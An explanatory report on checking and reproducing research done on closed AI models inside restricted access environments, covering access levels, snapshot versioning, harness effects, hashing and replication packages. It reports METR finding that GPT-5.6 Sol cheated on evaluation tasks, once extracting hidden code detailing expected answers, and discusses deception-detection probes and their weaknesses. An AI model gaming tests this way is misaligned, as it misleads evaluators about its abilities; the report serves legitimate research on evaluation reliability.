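# Reproducing and verifying findings made inside restricted model-access environments

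## What a restricted environment is and what it means to check a finding

A restricted environment is a computing environment where approved researchers can study a model or dataset but not take it away, and only reviewed outputs may leave. The custodian is the organisation that holds the material, admits the researchers and decides what may leave. Statistical offices have long given researchers access to confidential economic records this way, and drug companies have done the same with patient data from clinical trials. Restricted environments for advanced AI models are newer and exist mostly as proposals and pilots. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, uses the term "clean room" for an isolated space where people can analyse sensitive information with less risk of exposing it.

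This arrangement makes findings harder for outsiders to check. Ordinarily, a reader who doubts a computational result can ask for the data and code, rerun the analysis, and see whether it produces the published numbers. If the study was done in a restricted environment, the reader needs the custodian's consent to do that. In AI, the custodian is usually the company that built the model, so it has a stake in the outcome of the check.

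### Weights, activations and closed models

A language model is a very large file of numbers and the software that runs it. The numbers are the weights, which the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes as "the trained parameters that encode a model's capabilities". Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every question. Activations are the intermediate numbers the software computes, layer by layer, between a question and its answer, so they differ with every input. Researchers read them because they may carry information that the answer does not show.

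Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it themselves, and record its activations. A closed model's weights are not published, so outsiders can use it only through a chat product or an API, a programming interface that takes in text and returns text.

A custodian keeps the weights inside the environment because anyone who copies the file has the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasons for also holding back the full outputs of an experiment. An outsider can work out details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its layers, from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Activations and gradients (numbers showing how a small change to each weight would change the model's error) make reverse engineering easier still, and in some cases let an outsider recover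 parts of the weights. Records of safety tests can also describe ways around the safeguards.

The Royal United Services Institute, a London security think tank, published a longer list of such risks with support from Google. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), sorts the risks of giving evaluators access into seven categories, from model theft to accounts that stay open after the work has ended. These risks are decent reasons to keep raw activations inside the environment, but much weaker reasons to withhold, for example, a count of how many analyses a team ran.

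### One visit, from application to publication

In a hypothetical study, a university team suspects that a closed model's activations differ when the model gives a deceptive answer, and that a simple classifier could detect the difference. The team applies to the developer for access, specifying the research question, the internals it needs to read, the results it hopes to take out of the environment, and the snapshot it wants to study. A snapshot is one fixed, identified version of the weights together with the software that runs them.

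The developer then decides whether to grant access. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers' access programmes and found that companies can favour research that matches their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat, and that outsiders have little view of how they select projects. Approval also brings conditions. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that include non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what the task requires, and audit trails of who connected and what they did.

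Inside the environment, the team instructs the model to answer some questions truthfully and others deceptively, and records the activations. It then trains classifiers on the activations to tell the two kinds of answer apart. The team tries ten layers, two types of classifier and two ways of combining the activations of an answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes 40 settings. It scores all of them on the same 2,000 test items and keeps the best, which is right on 1,800, or 90%.

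Forty is a realistic number. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a study of this kind on an open-weight model, compared three types of classifier and three ways of handling tokens, and extracted activations from every layer. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained classifiers at each layer of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models with four strengths of regularisation (a brake on overfitting). The largest model has 62 layers, which gives 248 combinations of layer and strength for a single dataset.

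When the work is finished, the team asks to take out one summary table with the result of the best setting. A reviewer at the developer checks the table for confidential information but not for errors, finds nothing confidential, and approves its release. The team publishes its 90% result. The activations, the trained classifiers and the other 39 results stay inside the environment.

In the closest documented case, AVERI, an auditing institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute used OpenMined's PySyft software to evaluate Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's own account, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, each side's code was submitted and approved before it ran in secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected areas of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The evaluators could not see the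 weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the responses. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic and the UK's institute, which used an open model as a stand-in for a closed one. The Gemini evaluation put prompts to the model and collected its responses, whereas the invented team reads activations.

### How deep the access goes

The amount of model access a custodian gives a team affects what the team can find and what a later checker would need. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

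| Level | What the outsider can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read answers, including the model's written reasoning; try earlier versions and versions without safety training; switch filters off | System prompt, outline of training topics, list of safeguards, brief assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
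| AL2, grey-box | Train the model further on the outsider's own data; see the probabilities of output tokens; change how the model picks its next token | Settings used when the model runs, detailed description of the internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | Read and change activations and gradients in full; train with a custom objective; inspect the safety filters directly | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

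Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three phrases in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative"), though they acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways. They also allow a developer to mix levels. The invented team, for example, reads activations at many layers, which belongs to AL3, but may know no more about the training data than an AL1 evaluator would.

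The colour names are less settled than the table suggests. Charnock and colleagues put some access to activations under grey-box when they catalogue methods, but leave it out of their list for AL2. Hurel and colleagues, restating the same scheme, give AL2 a partial view of selected activations. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigating AI systems after an incident, a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records of tool use but no model internals. Readers of a study that reports only "grey-box access" therefore can't tell what access the researchers had, and a list of the actual permissions would be more useful. The term that best fits a restricted environment is "de facto white-box" access, from Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), where an outsider can run arbitrary processes on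 the model without copying its parameters.

Public examples of such access to a closed model's internals are hard to find. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluators had piloted white-box access to a closed model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, from March 2026, reports no known closed model whose internal states researchers receive. Both claims rest on public information, and private arrangements may exist, but the invented study assumes somewhat more access than has been documented. Time is also short. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A team on that schedule will struggle to finish its analysis, let alone repeat it.

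### Reproduction, replication and robustness

"Checking a result" can mean several things. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) separates them with four questions. Are the data and analysis clear enough for someone to check? When checked, do the data and analysis support the result? Can a new study in the same setting find the result again? Can a study in other settings find it?

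Reproduction covers the first two. The National Academies define it as obtaining consistent results using the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. For the invented study, a reproduction (or re-run) means running the team's code on the same snapshot and the same 2,000 items and checking whether the result is again 1,800. In many cases, the National Academies expect a re-run to agree almost to the last bit. But a successful re-run shows only that the computation gives the result the team reported, because it would also repeat any mistake in the code.

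Replication means obtaining consistent results in a new study of the same question, with its own data. Another team might write 2,000 new items, or collect deceptive answers in some other way. Agreement is a matter of degree, because two honest studies of a real effect will differ by chance. The National Academies use "generalisability" for results that hold in other contexts or populations. With AI models, the other context is often another model. A study of another model also collects new data, so this report counts it as a replication. These terms are not used consistently. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, adopted "reproduction" and "replication" with the opposite meanings.

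A robustness check keeps the data and the question but uses a different analysis that a competent person could defend. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports on a project with several hundred contributors that tested one claim from each of 100 published studies. At least five analysts per claim received the original data and chose how to analyse it. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34 of the 100 claims held up in every reanalysis. The original results had already passed a re-run, because the project dropped studies whose numbers it could not reproduce by following the published procedure.

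The percentages come from psychology, economics and neighbouring fields, so they shouldn't be applied to classifiers on activations, but the distinction between the two checks still holds. The invented team's 40 settings already amount to a small robustness check. If 35 of them score between 87% and 90%, the finding hardly depends on the choice of setting. If one scores 90% and the rest score near 60%, it depends almost entirely on that choice. The team knows which is the case, but its readers don't, because 39 of the scores are still inside the restricted environment.

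### What a sceptical peer would want to know

A peer checking the published 90% figure would start by identifying the model. The product name is not enough, because developers change the model behind it. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers did not offer transparent or stable enough versions, which hinders reproducible research. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, had already asked developers to keep old versions available to researchers after releasing new ones.

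A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file of any size. One common method, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters. The same file produces the same hash on any machine, but changing a single digit in a single weight produces a completely different one. Because the hash does not reveal what the file contains, a custodian can publish the hash of a model's weights without releasing the weights. Someone who re-runs the study a year later can then compare it with the hash of the file in use at that time. A hash of the code similarly helps the peer check whether the program in the archive is the one that produced the table. A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not which file the machine loaded during the study. Checking that requires attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about the software an enclave is running.

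Trying many settings and reporting the best one can also inflate a score. A score of 90% on 2,000 items has a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points. If all 40 settings had a true accuracy of 88.5% and made unrelated mistakes, the best would still score about 90% by luck. In practice the settings face the same items and their mistakes overlap, which reduces the effect, so 40 attempts on a test this large can inflate the result by a point or two at most. A peer should worry more about uncounted attempts, such as question sets the team dropped or answers it relabelled after a disappointing first run. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), another deception study, used a partial remedy, holding out 50 samples from each of three datasets to choose the best classifier on average. Choosing a setting on one set of items and scoring it on another removes the inflation that comes from picking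 the highest score, but only the records inside the environment can show that a team did so.

A peer cannot test from outside the environment whether a study's numbers can be reproduced. Either the peer or a certifier has to re-run the study inside it. A certifier is an independent person or body that re-runs a study and reports whether the published figures appear.

Even a perfect re-run would not show whether a finding holds elsewhere, and Kumar's results give good reason to check. Kumar measured classifiers by the chance that they score a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On data like the training data, they reached 0.998 or better at every model size. But the classifier trained on simple factual lies in the largest model scored only 0.147, far worse than guessing, on cases where the model's statement contradicts its own estimated belief.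 Changes of style, such as answering like a pirate or a poet, also reduced classifiers for that model to chance, although training on more varied styles brought them back to about 0.98 on styles not used in training. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie, and the classifiers flagged those examples just as readily, so they may have been detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

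Kumar could find all this because the weights were open, and anyone who doubts it can check because the code, data and classifiers are public. The hypothetical team's classifier might have the same faults, but the team's summary table would not show them.

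## Deciding what kind of check a claim needs

Re-running a study inside a restricted environment takes the custodian's consent, staff and computing time, so it makes sense to work out first which claims need a re-run. If a closed model writes a mathematical proof, a mathematician can check the proof without access to the model. But nobody can test the invented team's 90% without the model that produced the activations.

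James Michaelov of MIT and nine colleagues sort claims this way in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They ask whether access to a model through a public interface alone is enough for each of six research goals.

| Goal | What the researcher wants | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | To show that a system did something at least once | Yes | Yes |
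| Verifiable solution | To obtain an answer whose correctness others can test | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | To measure what a model does with given inputs | Only in principle, if the company solves versioning | Yes |
| Comparison | To measure two or more models against each other | Only in principle, if it solves versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Behavioural interpretability | To explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only in principle, if it also solves information restriction | Yes |
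| Mechanistic interpretability | To explain a model's behaviour from its internal states | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

The first two goals are undemanding because they involve no claim about what the model will do next time. An existence proof stays true even if the company withdraws the model the next day, and for a harmful behaviour one documented case may be enough to matter. The other four goals lead readers to expect the same result again. A study's wording determines which kind of claim it makes. "The model gave a false answer in this test" is an existence proof, but "the model is deceptive" is a general claim under Michaelov and colleagues' checklist for authors, which counts any attribution of a trait or capacity to a model as general.

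Their framework doesn't cover restricted environments. A team with a frozen snapshot and access to activations can pursue goals that are impossible through a chat window, so the lower rows of the table become easier to achieve. The top row becomes a little harder for outsiders. Anyone can type a reported prompt into a public chatbot, but when a behaviour appears only inside the environment, outsiders must rely on the team's account unless the custodian releases a transcript or a log.

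### Versions that change or disappear

The versioning problem is that a model's name can come to refer to a different model, so past results may no longer apply. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the models had to say whether numbers were prime. GPT-4 was right on 97.6% of 500 numbers in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

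Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They added 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. GPT-3.5 switched the other way. In most cases, none of the four snapshots did the divisions needed to check whether a number was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that later training had changed how the models behaved, and that there was no evidence of a lost capability.

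Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include equal numbers of primes and composites. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on that set, but GPT-4's March snapshot scored 84%, and the June snapshot again did poorly. This can be reconciled with Narayanan and Kapoor's result, because their test left out composites with factors below 30, while the revised set included even numbers such as 16,450. A model that recognizes the obvious composites and guesses "prime" for the rest would do well on the revised set and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

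Both sides agree that the behaviour changed a great deal while the model's name stayed the same, and they could debate the reason because OpenAI still offered both snapshots at the time. Michaelov and colleagues note that neither of the GPT-3.5 versions in the dispute is available any more.

Sometimes a provider withdraws a model with almost no notice. On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support for Codex, its code-writing model, by that Thursday. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer-science papers with Codex in the abstract, probably an undercount. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access, but only for a limited, unstated period. At the time, it kept snapshots of its newer models for three months. A researcher who repeats a Codex study on a newer model and gets a different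 result can't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 as a more recent case.

Michaelov and colleagues say that to address this, a company would have to let users choose an exact version, commit to keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and give outsiders grounds to trust both promises. They know of no company that does all three. A restricted environment with a frozen snapshot meets the first condition. The second requires a separate commitment to store the snapshot, keep hardware that can run it, and readmit people to use it. A published hash helps with the third but isn't enough on its own.

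Along with the weights, the snapshot has to cover quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory), the hardware type and the software version, because these can all change a model's output. Companies rarely disclose these three details for closed models.

A finding that can be reproduced on a perfectly preserved snapshot may not hold for later versions of the model. Suppose the developer in the invented study trains its model further in the month after the visit. A re-run on the old snapshot will still give 1,800 out of 2,000, but the model people now use may have different activations, and the classifier may no longer work on it. Checking whether it does would require a new study of the updated model.

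### Which part of the system produced the result

A chat product's output depends on more than the language model. The company may add a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's question), filters, web search or a calculator, and it chooses the rule for picking each token. Michaelov and colleagues call the difficulty of separating these influences the credit assignment problem.

Two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both from 3 September 2026, show how large the effect can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and its score compares how efficiently a model plays with how efficiently people do. A model plays through a harness, a program that passes it the game state, returns its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with the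 Provider Adapter harness.

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of losing their beginnings. The two harnesses' best scores came at different levels of reasoning effort, but that explains little of the gap between them. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter, and it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". At every effort level, changing the harness changed the score by more than 35 points.

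OpenAI had described the mechanism five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, that model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with its result.

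Both Astra scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. The mistake is to compare one model's score in one harness with another model's score in the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage did this, comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. ARC Prize can measure the effect of keeping the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, but it can't see that reasoning.

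Michaelov and colleagues currently see no reliable way around the problem for models behind a public interface, unless a company hosts the bare language model or lets researchers control everything around it. A restricted environment can offer this. The team can run the bare model, add a system prompt, then a filter, and see what each one changes.

The team still has to know what the custodian has loaded. If a filter blocks some of the deceptive answers in the invented study, those answers never reach the test set, and the classifier's 90% applies only to the ones that got through. An honesty instruction in the system prompt could shift the activations for every item. A later certifier therefore needs a list of everything that ran between the question and the recorded activations. If the team did study the bare model, the finding may not hold for the product, which has the system prompt and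 filters.

### What text output leaves out

Michaelov and colleagues illustrate their third difficulty, the information restriction problem, with a camper who has forgotten her pillow. She could stuff an old sweater with leaves but not with water. To find out whether a model's predictions reflect this, a researcher can compare the probabilities it assigns to "leaves" and "water" as the next word. Ordinary output may never contain either word, because both are unlikely. The researcher could instead ask the model which word makes more sense, but that tests its skill at answering questions, which favours larger and more heavily trained models.

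A doctor using a model for diagnosis would want to know how uncertain its answer is, and most methods for estimating this use the probabilities behind the answer. A model can output the words "80% confident", but that figure may not match those probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that gives researchers the probabilities of words they choose.

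A restricted environment with access to internals removes most of this restriction for the team. The team can read probabilities and activations, so the "no" for mechanistic interpretability becomes, at best, the "sometimes" that applies to open-weight models. The main thing still missing is access to the training data. If the invented team took its questions from a public dataset that the developer also trained on, part of the signal in the activations might come from familiar text rather than deception. The deepest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose includes a breakdown of the training data, but even that may be too coarse to rule this out.

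The team's access does not help readers check the study's findings. A summary table gives them even less to test than a public chatbot would.

### Results that anyone can check without the model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Outsiders could check many of the results even though they had no access to the model.

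Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A reader can download the file, run the checker and learn whether each step follows from the ones before. The validity of a proof that passes doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the number of failed attempts. The number of attempts does matter for a classifier's score, which can be inflated by picking the best of 40 classifiers.

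Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the title. A Lean check also can't show that a result is new. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results, all with Lean proofs according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Experts later told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

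Results without a Lean version need ordinary review by mathematicians. On 7 October, a day after releasing them, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It revised fourteen more. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit did, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the majority that no computer has checked.

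This kind of review is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London reviewed thirty manuscripts in his own field and thought seven were relevant, but only one of those seven had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The developer's confidence is not a good substitute for review. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published attempts at the ten research-level First Proof problems, and experts then found an error in one it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

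The release also contains claims about the model, for example that an average result took computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A proof checker can't test such a claim, and an outsider would need the model, the prompts and a record of the failures to do so. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI has not named the model or published the prompts. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems the model could not solve. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the independent mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted want companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that the scientific community can't use. Under the framework, each theorem is a verifiable solution, while the model's success rate is an evaluation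 that only OpenAI can repeat.

Some safety findings are as easy to check as the Lean proofs. If a closed model finds a flaw in software, other people can run the attack on a test copy to see whether it works. A claim about the model's activations gives people without access to the model nothing comparable to test.

### The minimum check for each claim

The table below applies the six goals to a restricted environment and adds a seventh row for claims about models in general. The checks are inferences from the cases above, not proposals by Michaelov and colleagues. How much further evidence a scientific field should demand is a separate dispute.

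| Type of claim | Example from the invented study | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable solution | None, since every result depends on the model | Check the solution itself, by computer if possible and otherwise by expert review |
| Existence proof | "The model once gave a false answer when told to" | A released transcript or log entry that identifies the snapshot |
| Evaluation | "The best classifier was right on 1,800 of 2,000 items" | A re-run with the same snapshot, code, settings and items, plus a count of the settings tried |
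| Comparison | "Deception is easier to detect in this model than in the previous one" | Re-runs on both snapshots with the same surrounding software |
| Behavioural interpretability | "Safety training makes the model refuse more requests to lie" | A re-run that includes versions of the model differing only in that training |
| Mechanistic interpretability | "The activations carry a signal of deception" | A re-run with access to activations, the scores of all 40 settings, and new items that test other explanations |
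| Claim about models in general | "Language models carry a signal of deception" | Replication on other models, which can include open-weight ones |

The team's published result belongs in two of these rows. The count of 1,800 correct items is an evaluation result, which a certifier can confirm by re-running the code. The claim that the classifier detects deception is mechanistic, and re-running the code would not settle it. Kumar's classifiers also flagged correct answers when the model had been told to lie, so the certifier would need new items of that kind to test whether this classifier does the same. Collecting activations for those items would require more time inside the environment.

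If the custodian won't allow that, the team can publish the narrower claim that, on this snapshot, a classifier could tell from an answer, with 90% accuracy, whether the model had been instructed to lie or to be truthful. The re-run and the count of settings are enough to check that claim.

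## Preparing a study so that others can re-run it

Re-running the invented study requires the original code, settings, snapshot and items. The team has to arrange for someone to keep all of these before its visit, because it loses access when the visit ends. Economists use the term "replication package" for the code, instructions, identifiers and access description that another person needs to re-run a study. For a closed model, part of the package is public and part stays with the custodian.

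### Register the question, the analysis and the scoring rule

The team first publishes a dated plan, before it has any results. The plan states the question, the source of the items, the 40 settings, how the team will choose among them, and the rule for scoring an answer. Because the scoring rule is published in advance, the team can't try several and keep the one that gives the best number.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task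 forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, Sol's time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards them, it has no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. Each of these rules is defensible, but the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest.

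METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, so readers know that it didn't choose 11.3 after seeing the alternatives. But METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust, because they also depend on how well it detects cheating. A plan should therefore include criteria for when a result is unusable, as well as rules for scoring it.

The invented team must similarly choose whether to label answers by the instruction the model received or by whether the answer is true. Suppose it tells the model to lie on 1,000 of the 2,000 items, and the model gives the correct answer anyway on 300 of them (30%, within the range Kumar found). The classifier flags 270 of those 300 as deceptive. If labels follow the instruction, those 270 verdicts are correct, and the classifier gets 1,800 of the 2,000 items right, or 90%. If labels follow the truth of the answer, the 270 become errors and the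 other 30 become correct, which lowers the total to 1,560, or 78%. A reader who sees only "90%" needs to know that the team chose in advance to label by instruction.

Before collecting their main data for *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) committed the protocol, code, inputs and their own predictions to a code repository. They dated later amendments. In the first of their two studies, the program would not start unless its files matched the committed versions. In one extension of the work, a control run crashed once, and because the plan required every control run to pass, they had to report the whole extension as inconclusive. They now advise deciding in advance how to treat occasional crashes.

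### Name the snapshot and keep it

Next, the custodian names the snapshot and agrees in writing to keep it for a stated period. Otherwise, a certifier may test a different model under the same name. The experiments in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) called a model through the alias "jev-latest", and the main runs didn't record which version they used. A separate test on the same day recorded version 1.13.0 for all 2,250 requests. The main runs very likely used that version too, but nobody can now confirm it.

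Providers can also withdraw a snapshot during a study. Ayyagari (2026) planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini snapshot in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one before the work was finished. Ayyagari works at Google and was using Google's platform, so close ties to the provider are not much protection.

The retention period should start at publication, not at the end of the visit. A twelve-month period counted from the visit could run out while the paper is still under review, before peers have had a chance to read the result and question it. The agreement also has to cover the whole snapshot and suitable hardware, not just the weights file.

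If the custodian also keeps the intermediate files, a certifier who gets a different score can find out where the difference arose. They can first run the classifier on the stored activations, then extract new activations from the stored answers, and finally have the model answer the questions again. The raw activations are cheap to store. If the invented team's 2,000 answers average 100 tokens, and each of ten layers produces 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, the activations take up about 32 gigabytes.

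### Publish hashes of what stays inside

Some of the material can't leave the environment, perhaps because the prompts describe ways around the model's safeguards, but the team can still publish a hash of each withheld file: the prompts, the code if it is confidential, the model's answers, the scores of all 40 settings, and the list of which items the best classifier got right. When a certifier later opens the stored files, matching hashes show that neither the team nor the custodian has swapped or edited them since the hashes were published. Ding and colleagues did this for third-party code patches and solutions that they chose not to redistribute.

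An outsider can work out a withheld file's content from its hash if the content is easy to guess. If the file contains only a whole number between 0 and 2,000, the outsider can hash all 2,001 possibilities and see which one matches. The team can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and leaving the string with the custodian. It should also label each hash with the file's role in the study. Otherwise, a team could publish hashes for five versions of its results and later reveal only the most flattering one.

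For prompts, the file to hash is the exact text that reached the model. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the template for Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the system prompt. In tests that ran across two days, the change of date alone made the answers to as many as 37.6% of prompts diverge, and the divergence looked just like a hardware fault. The differences went away when they held the date constant.

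### Package the software

The team's code relies on other people's libraries, and an update to one of them can make a re-run fail or give a different result without an error. The usual remedy is a container image, a file that bundles a program with the exact libraries it needs. The team identifies the image by its hash.

Lars Vilhuber checks replication packages for the American Economic Association's journals. For a talk, he tried to re-run a short script from a 2023 economics paper that sends a question to ChatGPT (Vilhuber 2024, *Reproducibility in an AI World*). The package had no list of library versions, so he wrote one. The script then prompted him to type in his access key instead of reading the stored one. After he fixed that, it failed because OpenAI's library had dropped a function, and when he went back to the old version, OpenAI's server rejected the request because his account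 had no credit. The only problem related to AI came when the script finally ran and gave a different list of answers from the published one.

Even a careful package can miss something. Ding and colleagues measured how much the surroundings matter when no model is involved. They started from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, and took 1,929 recorded verdicts on whether a piece of its code passed a set of tests. They then ran the tests on the same code six more times. Only two verdicts varied between ordinary re-runs, but 23 (1.19%) contradicted the archive all six times:

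- seven followed a change in the official list of required tests
- nine were on tasks whose tests fetch a web page, which the isolated re-runs could not reach
- seven, all on one task, had no identified cause and did not recur on a second machine.

When Ding and colleagues switched to rebuilt container images, 16 verdicts (0.83%) changed. The changes didn't alter which version of the agent was best or how the three variants of the system ranked. However, the best version led by 13 tasks, and they warn that the result doesn't apply when scores are close. The nine web-page failures are especially relevant to restricted environments, which may have no internet connection, so the package has to include every file that the code would otherwise download.

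They also found that a package can work for one result and fail for others. They tested 11 tasks, chosen because they were at risk, with a stored set of libraries built around the official solution. The official solution passed every time, but 6 of 15 other solutions that the benchmark had accepted failed. The invented team could make the same mistake by including only the libraries that its best setting needs. A certifier would then reproduce the 90% but be unable to run some of the other 39 settings.

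Studies of agents, which write and run programs over many steps, also have to specify the machine the agents run on. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), one Claude model scored 6 percentage points higher on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 coding benchmark with unlimited computing resources than with strict limits. On SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends stating both the resources each task is guaranteed and the limit at which the system stops the task. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0.

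### Write instructions for a stranger and supply a mock model

Vilhuber asks for a single main script that runs everything in order without manual steps. Of 8,280 replication packages from about 20 leading economics journals, only 31% had one. Without one, anyone re-running the study has to guess the order of the steps, and a wrong guess may change the result.

The instructions should also explain how to get access, as Vilhuber asks economists with confidential data to do. For a closed model, they should list whom to apply to, who is eligible, what the applicant must sign, which permissions the study needs (such as reading activations at ten layers), and how long the run takes on what hardware. Without these details, even a complete package may be unusable, because nobody outside the original team knows how to get access to the model.

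A mock model lets peers test the code without access to the restricted environment. It is a small program that accepts the same commands as the closed model and returns made-up activations in the same format. Peers can install the package, run it from start to finish, and find missing files and broken steps before they take up the custodian's time. The Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite pilot used mock interfaces.

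A mock that returns random numbers can also show whether the code leaks the right answers into the test. Random activations contain no information about deception, so a classifier should get about half of 2,000 evenly split items right. The best of 40 settings might reach 52% or 53% by luck. A score of 80% would mean that answers are leaking, for example because the classifier was trained on items that it is later tested on. A small open-weight model makes a more realistic mock because it produces real activations. Neither kind of mock provides evidence about the closed model.

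The table lists what the invented team's package would contain.

| Part | What the public gets | What the custodian keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Full text with dated amendments | A copy |
| Snapshot | Name, hash and retention date | Weights, serving software and suitable hardware |
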